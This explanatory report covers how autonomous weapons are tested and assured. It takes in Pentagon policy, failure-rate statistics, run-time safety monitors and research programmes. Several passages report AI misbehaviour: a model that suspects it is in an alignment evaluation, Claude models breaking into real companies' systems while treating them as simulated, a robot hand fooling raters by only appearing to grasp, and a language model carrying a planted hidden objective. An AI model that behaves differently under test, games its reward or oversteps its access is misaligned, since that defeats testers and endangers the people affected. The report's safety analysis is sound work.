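Realistic tests must show that a weapon functions as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

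The directive's broad definition of failure includes decoys, jamming, operator error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so an army could not excuse a mistaken strike because the enemy had repainted its lorries. But minimising failures means only reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive makes a senior official responsible for work on minimum reliability thresholds but does not set any itself.

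After the initial operational tests, any change to the weapon requires further testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This helps when the enemy changes its camouflage, but each reprogramming requires more testing.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles are exempt, and this exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery protecting an airfield. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2026 defence act includes a provision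 on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Weapons that attack only targets or a "specific target group" chosen by an operator count as semi-autonomous, so they need testing but not the senior review. A model of tank is not a specific group, so the earlier example of a loitering munition that searched a box for any launcher of one type would count as autonomous. Other cases are less clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

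### The overdue rewrite

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the public statement of policy. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopts that definition, it will be hard to satisfy, because tests within the intended conditions cannot establish how a system performs outside them.

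The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also make the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

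### The test office and its manual

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the office approves test plans for major programmes and sets standards for retesting. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that some of the office's work was redundant and affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly.

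In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the effects. Authorised civilian positions had fallen from 126 to 30, and weapon programmes under the office's oversight from 265 to 173. A letter from members of Congress, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes these figures. An official gave DefenseScoop a starting figure of 82 civilians, probably lower because some authorised positions were vacant. The auditors also found that some remaining staff had to oversee weapons in fields they did not know, and that staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. By the end of July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

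The directive's testing rules still apply to weapons that the office does not oversee, but the military service that wants such a weapon does most of the checking itself. The number of weapons to test will probably grow, since the Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

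The office's manual on testing AI, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), took effect five months before the cuts. Its rules might have exposed several of the failures described earlier. Testers must keep an independent set of data that the developers never see, and must include examples unlike the training data. They must also consider that training again on the same data can produce a different model, and that compressing a model to fit a weapon's hardware can change its behaviour.

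The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing "has become challenging for many AI components". The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover dogfighting agents or language models.

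### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a reviewer wants evidence that a weapon will make at most one wrongful engagement in every 1,000 opportunities. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The estimate that the X-62A's 21 flights were compatible with violations on up to 13% of flights came from the exact version of this formula. To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day:

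| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82 years |
| Above 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 820 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 28,000, nearly thirty times better than the standard.

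Each trial must also give the weapon a chance to make the mistake in question. Testers would learn nothing about how the weapon responds to buses from 3,000 flights over a range containing only tanks, and 3,000 video frames of one tractor are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The number of trials needed also depends on whether the risk limit applies per mission or per vehicle. If a loitering munition inspects 40 civilian vehicles per mission, keeping the risk per mission to 1 in 1,000 requires an error rate of about 1 in 40,000 per vehicle. To show that, testers would need about 120,000 encounters with civilian vehicles without an error.

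These numbers are easier to reach for a recogniser than for a complete weapon, because testers don't have to fire the weapon. They can carry the camera and software on an ordinary aircraft and record when the munition would have attacked. Simulated trials are even cheaper, but the bound then applies only to the weapon's failure rate in the simulator.

International humanitarian law does not set a numerical threshold for errors, such as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an army that launched 10,000 munitions, each with one opportunity for a mistake, would expect ten wrongful strikes. Whether that is acceptable depends on who would be hurt and what the attacks would achieve. For attacks in an evacuated valley, 300 trials without a mistake might be plenty of testing.

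### Failures too rare to test for

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the extreme case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers often require that the most critical aircraft software fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this standard takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years.

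Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid so much testing. One is to extrapolate from how quickly engineers are finding and fixing bugs, but they concluded that this would still require excessive testing. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and compare the outputs. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But confirming that rate directly would take about 300 million runs, and experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Recognisers trained on the same pictures also tend to fail on the same inputs.

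Few weapons need to be as reliable as an airliner's flight controls, but testing becomes impractical long before it can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion. This applies to evidence from running a system and counting failures, so a reviewer who needs a much lower rate than such tests can show has to establish it another way, for example with a search limit that ordinary code enforces and engineers have proved correct.

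### Conditions nobody sampled

The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of conditions from which testers drew their trials. Suppose 5% of a weapon's missions will take place in snow. If the tests have the same mix, 150 of the 3,000 trials are in snow, and the bound for snow alone is 2%, twenty times the overall figure. If no trials are in snow, the tests give no bound for snow. A weapon that made a wrongful engagement on 10% of its snow missions could then have an overall rate of about 6 in 1,000, even though the tests appeared to rule out any rate above 1 in 1,000. Changes in camera angle, traffic or building use can have the same effect.

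Testing against the directive's "adaptive adversaries" is harder, because an enemy does not choose conditions at random. Suppose one paint pattern in 1,000 fools a recogniser. Testers who try patterns at random will see about one failure in 1,000 trials. An enemy who captures the munition can try patterns until one works, then paint it on every lorry, and the failure rate approaches 100%. Testers can search for such patterns in the same way and report how long the search took, which would be useful to a reviewer but would not give a failure rate.

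### What an update does to the evidence

A retrained recogniser is a new system, and results from the old trials apply to it only to the extent that it behaves like its predecessor. If engineers update the weights every three weeks, repeating the full test each time would take more than 140 trials a day.

Engineers can check an updated recogniser more cheaply by replaying old recordings. Suppose the original version passed its 3,000 trials, and engineers run both versions on 3,000 recorded encounters not used for training. If the answers match every time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of disagreement. The new version's failure rate in those conditions is then at most 2 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence in the two bounds together. Engineers should compare each update with the original version, because comparing it only with the previous one adds another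 1 in 1,000 to the bound each time.

Replaying recordings of earlier trials through updated software does not help with the cases the update is meant to change, such as vehicles with new camouflage, which need new trials. It also works poorly for software that steers, because once the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the camera would see.

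### Models that recognise tests

Counting failures also works only if a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. A plain target recogniser cannot detect that it is being tested. It may do better on a familiar test range, but only because the data there differ from the data it meets in use. Agents built on large language models can reason about their situation, including whether they are being tested.

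In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If suspicion affects the model's behaviour, most of the trials provide little evidence of how it acts when it is not suspicious. At that rate, only 120 of 3,000 clean trials would be free of suspicion, and counting only those raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 2.5%.

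If a model considers that it might be in a test, that does not prove that it behaves differently as a result. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as when Claude models broke into real companies' systems while describing the internet around them as simulated. Testers need to know whether a model's beliefs about its surroundings change what it does. The Pentagon's 2024 manual has no procedure for this because it excludes generative AI.

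### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly about whether AI models were ready to control weapons. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

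Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement on 26 February that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that supplying them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He acknowledged that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes as a blacklisting.

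Anthropic sued, and the first rulings differed. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington, hearing a parallel case, declined to suspend the designation. Neither court decided whether the models were reliable enough.

The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, presents it as a response to the dispute. Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how they use AI, and companies must not be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

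Anthropic had the stronger case on the technical question. The Pentagon's own manual excluded generative AI because the test procedures were immature, so nobody had an accepted way to show that a language model was reliable enough to select targets. The directive requires the people who want to field a weapon to supply that evidence, but it gives the decision to senior officials, not to suppliers. The government also reasonably worries about a weapon that its maker can switch off in the middle of a mission. The government's ban on unapproved modifications would also help testers, because an unannounced update could invalidate thousands of trials.

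The threat to end contracts is more troubling because it may discourage suppliers from voicing doubts about their own products. Those doubts matter under the Galić standard, because if a supplier has warned an army that a model is not reliable enough for a task, the army would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have expected the model to fail.

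## Research programmes that could make learned weapons more predictable

Three thousand trials without a failure cannot show how a weapon will behave in conditions that the trials did not include. The research most useful to a reviewer or commander would find ways to limit in advance the harm a weapon can do in such conditions, whatever its learned part does. Run-time assurance comes closest to this. It uses a simple, trusted monitor that overrides a complicated controller when the controller is about to break a safety limit. American F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot as the controller. Newer research programmes aim to give guarantees about learned systems themselves, but have achieved much less so far.

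### The ground-collision system

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses an incident from May 2016 to explain how monitors such as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) work. A student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

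A rule such as "stay above the ground" is not enough, because a diving jet can obey it until the moment of impact. The monitor therefore keeps calculating the path the jet would follow if it started its escape manoeuvre now. The F-16 has only one such manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5g. The software compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. The jet is safe for now if, at every moment t on the escape path,

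height(t) − terrain(t) − buffer ≥ 0

When the jet's path is about to enter the buffer, the software takes over and flies the manoeuvre. It hands control back as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

The prediction needs only ordinary physics. On the simplified flight equations in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a jet at constant speed V that pulls n times the force of gravity out of a dive at angle γ loses

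(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

in height. At 400 knots in a 60-degree dive, a 5g pull costs about 510 metres. If the jet first needs a second to level its wings, it loses another 180 metres, so the software has to act at least 690 metres above the ground, plus the buffer.

The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before escape became impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a part it depends on has failed.

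The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory says that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is an estimate of what the system can do, and the rescue counts do not show how often it failed. Still, few safety methods for complex controllers have a record this good in daily use.

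Auto GCAS works whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or reckless, and its designers did not have to predict which. It would work the same way if a neural network replaced the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that engineers need not verify the monitor again when they change the main controller. That would solve part of the problem with frequent updates, because a proof about the monitor would still hold after a retraining that made 3,000 earlier trials of the network obsolete. They add that engineers using a monitor still need some confidence in the controller itself.

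### From altitude to a search box

A monitor of this kind could also keep a munition inside its search box. The software tested on the X-62A, the modified F-16 used for the AI dogfights, enforced such a boundary along with limits on altitude and g-force. It blends commands instead of switching abruptly between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit. The escape manoeuvre was a level turn, which has a radius of V²/(g tan φ) at speed V and bank angle φ. A small munition flying at 40 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees would have a turn radius of about 160 metres, so its software would have to start the turn at least that far inside the edge of the box.

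The guarantee holds for a mathematical model that treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. In the tests, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. A safety margin can absorb an error that small. A human pilot flew the tests, so the software's ability to restrain a learned agent remains untested in flight, although the mathematics is the same.

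### Why civilians are harder to monitor

| What the monitor needs | Avoiding the ground | Avoiding civilians |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement | Height, speed and angle from instruments | A judgement about who is in a picture |
| A map | Terrain, which hardly changes | People, who move and go indoors |
| A prediction | The physics of a pull-up | Where people will be at impact |
| A safe fallback | Level the wings and climb | Hold fire, but only before release |

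The measurement is the main obstacle. The monitor would need its own recogniser to detect civilians, and that recogniser would have the same weaknesses that made a monitor necessary. If both recognisers learned from similar pictures, they would probably miss the same people.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by monitoring something broader that instruments can measure. A munition could abort if anything warm or moving comes within 60 metres of the target, without trying to tell a farmer from a soldier. This rule would also spare many soldiers, and it would fail to detect a family asleep in a cellar. The munition would abort so often that troops might switch the monitor off. In an evacuated area, where almost nothing should be moving, the monitor would rarely stop an attack.

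The fallback can also cause harm. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) describes a San Francisco accident in which another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then moved to the kerb, which is normally sensible after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet because it had no sensors underneath. Similarly, a reviewer should ask where a munition will come down if it aborts, and whether its warhead will be safe by then.

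### Assured Autonomy and AI Quantified

DARPA began its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to continually assure the safety of machines with learned parts. Engineers would verify as much as possible before use, monitor the machine during use, and update the written argument for its safety as evidence came in. One product was NNV, software from Vanderbilt University that calculates which positions and speeds a machine with a learned controller can reach.

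The programme also demonstrated run-time assurance. In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues reported on a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Several different monitors checked for danger, and the aircraft stayed safe even when the network was defective. A runway suits this method because surveyors have mapped its centreline and satellite navigation can show how far the aircraft is from it, whereas there is no comparable reference for checking whether a lorry is military.

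Assured Autonomy has ended, but its methods can already help a reviewer with steering, speed and distance. A newer and more ambitious DARPA programme, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, is based on the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when an AI system's capabilities "will or will not manifest, and why". DARPA objects to testing models with quizzes designed for people, because a model that answers a question correctly may fail on a reworded version.

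This is very close to what a reviewer needs to know. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes a programme in which mathematicians and theorists develop the guarantees and a second group tests them on large models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing and build a set of evaluation tools, MAGNET. The announcement described work still to come, so the hypothesis was some way from being confirmed at the end of 2025.

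As with distribution shift, any such guarantee will have to assume something about how new conditions relate to old ones. A theorem that covered every rewording of a question would be an advance, because people can describe what a rewording is, but it is much harder to define every way an enemy might disguise a lorry. The programme's call for proposals also concerned generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), so its results may not carry over to a small target recogniser.

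DARPA's 2026 plans continue in this direction. Its CLARA programme asks researchers to combine learned prediction with rule-based reasoning for uses such as planning courses of action (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). A reviewer could read the rules, but a correct rule about launchers still gives the wrong answer if the learned part has mistaken a crane for a launcher. In June, DARPA (2026) published a research agenda, drawn up after a workshop with eight leading AI companies, that puts security and reliability first.

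### Britain's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £59 million on a programme to provide mathematical guarantees for AI's work. Researchers write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, then a specification of acceptable behaviour, and finally a proof or similar evidence, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification. AI agents do much of the laborious work, and a small, trusted program checks the result.

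In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 plan, programme director Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. This is unusually close to the legal question, because a commander who had such a limit for a proposed strike would have much of what the proportionality rule requires. Calculating the limit would require a model of where civilians are and how they move, however, and the certificate would be only as reliable as that model. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully.

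The programme has moved away from physical machines. When it began in 2024, it planned to demonstrate AI with safety guarantees in areas such as energy and transport. In late 2025 it cancelled its machine-learning strand, and then-director David Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop. The £18 million set aside for the strand went to proof tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and is instead giving eight cybersecurity projects £22 million. Existing projects on physical systems will run to their planned end. One has produced mathematical models of drug supply chains after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. The programme ends in late 2027.

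The change makes the programme less relevant to target recognition but perhaps more relevant to the rest of a munition. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA project, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack by security testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. A munition's search box gives no protection if an enemy can hack the code that enforces it. Proofs for the navigation, the clock and the abort command would strengthen the limits that matter most when the recogniser is wrong. Cheaper proof tools would make it practical to repeat the proofs after every software change.

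### Auditing what a recogniser uses

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a network. For a target recogniser, its main use would be to find shortcuts before an enemy exploits them or they cause an accident. The most informative results so far come from changing the input, as Shaya did by blacking out the MSTAR vehicles, but Shaya already knew to suspect the background when choosing that test.

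Finding a clue that a network relies on is much harder when nobody suspects it. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image networks to rely on planted clues, such as a visible tag or a slight blur in the background. They applied three kinds of explanation method, including maps that highlight influential parts of the image. The methods were poor at revealing the clue when the user did not know what to look for, especially when it was the blur. Some maps also pointed to a planted clue in networks that did not use it.

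Defence ministries could turn this experiment into a routine check on their auditors. Suppose a separate team trains 20 recognisers, each with a different hidden shortcut, and the auditors find 15 of the shortcuts. Their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. A reviewer who later reads "no shortcuts found" would have an estimate of how often the auditors miss shortcuts like those in the trial. Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise in 2025 on a language model with a planted hidden objective, and three of four teams found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, which is a good reason for ministries to insist on access to both when they buy a weapon.

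An audit can help engineers decide which conditions to test and which to exclude. If auditors find that a recogniser uses shadows, for instance, engineers can exclude overcast days from the operating conditions until somebody has measured the effect. An audit cannot limit harm by itself, because auditors may miss a flaw in the network.

### Learning the goal instead of writing it

Reward-learning research addresses the problem behind the CoastRunners boat, which circled for points because its engineers had written the wrong reward. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A model learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. But a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so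 that it only appeared to grasp it. A weapon trained on analysts' ratings of strike videos could similarly learn to make strikes look clean on video.

A second approach treats the written reward as a clue to what the engineers wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this inverse reward design. If w̃ is the reward they wrote and w is the one they meant, then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

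The term P(w̃ | w) is high if following the written reward w̃ in the training environment would have produced good results as judged by w. In the paper's example, a robot trained on grass and dirt later encounters lava. Training included no lava, so the written reward assigns it no sensible value. Every possible value for lava is therefore about equally consistent with what the engineers wrote, so a cautious robot goes around it.

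Avoiding unfamiliar objects would suit a dogfighting agent that meets its first parachute or airliner. But the agent would have to notice that the object is new, which depends on the imperfect detectors discussed with the Patriot case. Avoiding everything unfamiliar may also be impossible in a battle. Reward learning can make a bad goal less likely, but it does not limit the damage if the goal is still wrong.

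Hobbs and colleagues describe "shields", run-time monitors that block unsafe actions while an agent is learning. Engineers should keep the shield on in service, because an agent that has always trained behind one may depend on it.

### Why training chat models to refuse does little here

Much of the best-known alignment work concerns what chat models say. Developers train them to be honest and polite, and to refuse requests for help with things like making a nerve agent. This training reduces misuse by the public but does almost nothing to improve a target recogniser, which receives images instead of requests and has no way to refuse. If a recogniser mistakes a school bus for a target, the error is factual, and teaching the model better values would not fix it.

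Refusal training is of limited help even in a weapon that contains a language model, because the user is a soldier with lawful authority and the usual danger is that a permitted order leads to an unexpected result. A model trained to refuse requests that sound harmful may also refuse a lawful order during an attack, or accept an unlawful one that is blandly worded. Either would make the weapon harder to predict. Holding fire when an image looks unfamiliar is a different mechanism, because it depends on evidence about the target rather than the wording of the order.

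Other alignment research is more useful for weapons that plan their own actions. Studies of reward hacking show testers what to look for, and research on models that recognise when they are being tested helps testers judge whether to trust trial results. This work would matter a great deal if armies put language-model agents in charge of drones, but it has little relevance to a munition whose recogniser is fixed after training.

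### Would safer weapons mean fewer deaths?

Assurance research is worthwhile because armies are already using these weapons, and engineers can fix the errors they find in testing before those errors kill someone. Cummings argues for certification and physical test ranges on these grounds. She considers a general ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs household devices and plans aircraft routes.

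Cummings's best evidence comes from self-driving cars in California in 2023. About half of their crashes may have happened because a car braked for a nonexistent obstacle and the driver behind ran into it. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users. Missed obstacles accounted for 10% and planning mistakes for 7%, and the designers had anticipated only these two types. The estimate of half is probably too high, since human drivers are also hit from behind in about 30% of their crashes, and Cummings reports in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* only twice as many false detections as missed obstacles. Even so, years of simulation had not revealed the most common problems. A test range would help, though enemies and fleeing civilians are harder to reproduce there than traffic.

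Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, object that better autonomous weapons may make wars more frequent. Even if the weapons obey the rules of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, a government that can fight without losing its own soldiers faces less political resistance to starting a war. This effect grows as the weapons improve, so better machine learning cannot solve the problem.

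The argument holds arithmetically if autonomous weapons make wars frequent enough to offset the lives saved in each one. If the weapons cut civilian deaths per war by 20%, a 25% increase in the frequency of wars would cancel that gain. Nobody knows the real figures. The paper relies on historical comparisons and political reasoning, and governments also start or avoid wars for reasons that have little to do with casualties. Honest assurance can delay a weapon as well as improve it, because a failed test gives officials a reason not to field it.

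*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, describes an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. Reducing such errors would make war less likely, which is a reason to want more assurance. The group also warns that engineers who keep adjusting a weapon to pass its tests in temperate Europe may make it worse in the tropics, even if the original training data included jungle. They want AI researchers involved in regulation from start to finish.

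They also worry that military demand will close off research through secrecy, travel restrictions and limits on publication. This would also damage assurance, because outside specialists could no longer check the data as they did with MSTAR. Governments could reduce the tension by funding open research on monitors, proofs and auditing, with civilian vehicles and aircraft as the test cases. Armies could use this work, but it would add little to a weapon's range or killing power. The argument about the frequency of war needs a political answer, such as the transparency about deployments that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose.

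### Barring generative AI from weapon control

Cummings makes an exception to her view on bans for generative AI. She wants governments to prohibit it from controlling or guiding any weapon, directly or remotely, until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate (produce fabricated output) and developers have realistic places to test it. She thinks human supervision would not solve the problem, because operators who face many false reports under time pressure tend to stop questioning the machine's output. The military developed drones for 30 years before first deploying them in 1995, whereas generative AI had no military development. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly argues that such models cannot handle situations unlike their training data, and that disputes over companies' "red lines" distract from this problem.

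Some of Cummings's evidence is out of date. She cites tests where GPT-4, a model from 2023, produced a workable plan in only about 12% of attempts. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could rebuild a 16,000-line scientific program by itself, a task that Ammann's plan estimates at 2 to 17 weeks of human work. A frozen recogniser also normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences, and developers can largely switch off the randomness in a language model, contrary to Cummings's statement that neural networks give different outputs each time. Repeatable outputs would not make either system predictable on new inputs.

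Cummings's main condition does not depend on old benchmarks, because even a much more accurate model can be unsuitable for a weapon if nobody can say where its remaining errors will fall. She acknowledges the argument that these systems cannot mature without exposure to the real world, and answers that they should get it on test ranges before anyone relies on them in battle. That seems right for selecting and attacking targets, particularly while the Pentagon's own test manual leaves out generative AI. Congress may disagree, since the Arms Control Association describes the Senate's draft defence bill as largely supportive of wider Pentagon use of generative AI and agents.

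A ban on machine learning in weapon control might also not cover software that suggests targets to human planners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the spread of machine learning into such wider uses is more urgent than autonomy itself, and cites the reported use of Claude through the Maven system in the Iran war. A planner who approves a list of suggested targets keeps formal control of the weapon, but a fabricated detail on the list can still send a missile to the wrong building. A software check that needs no machine learning could block any target without a recent, dated source that a person has checked.
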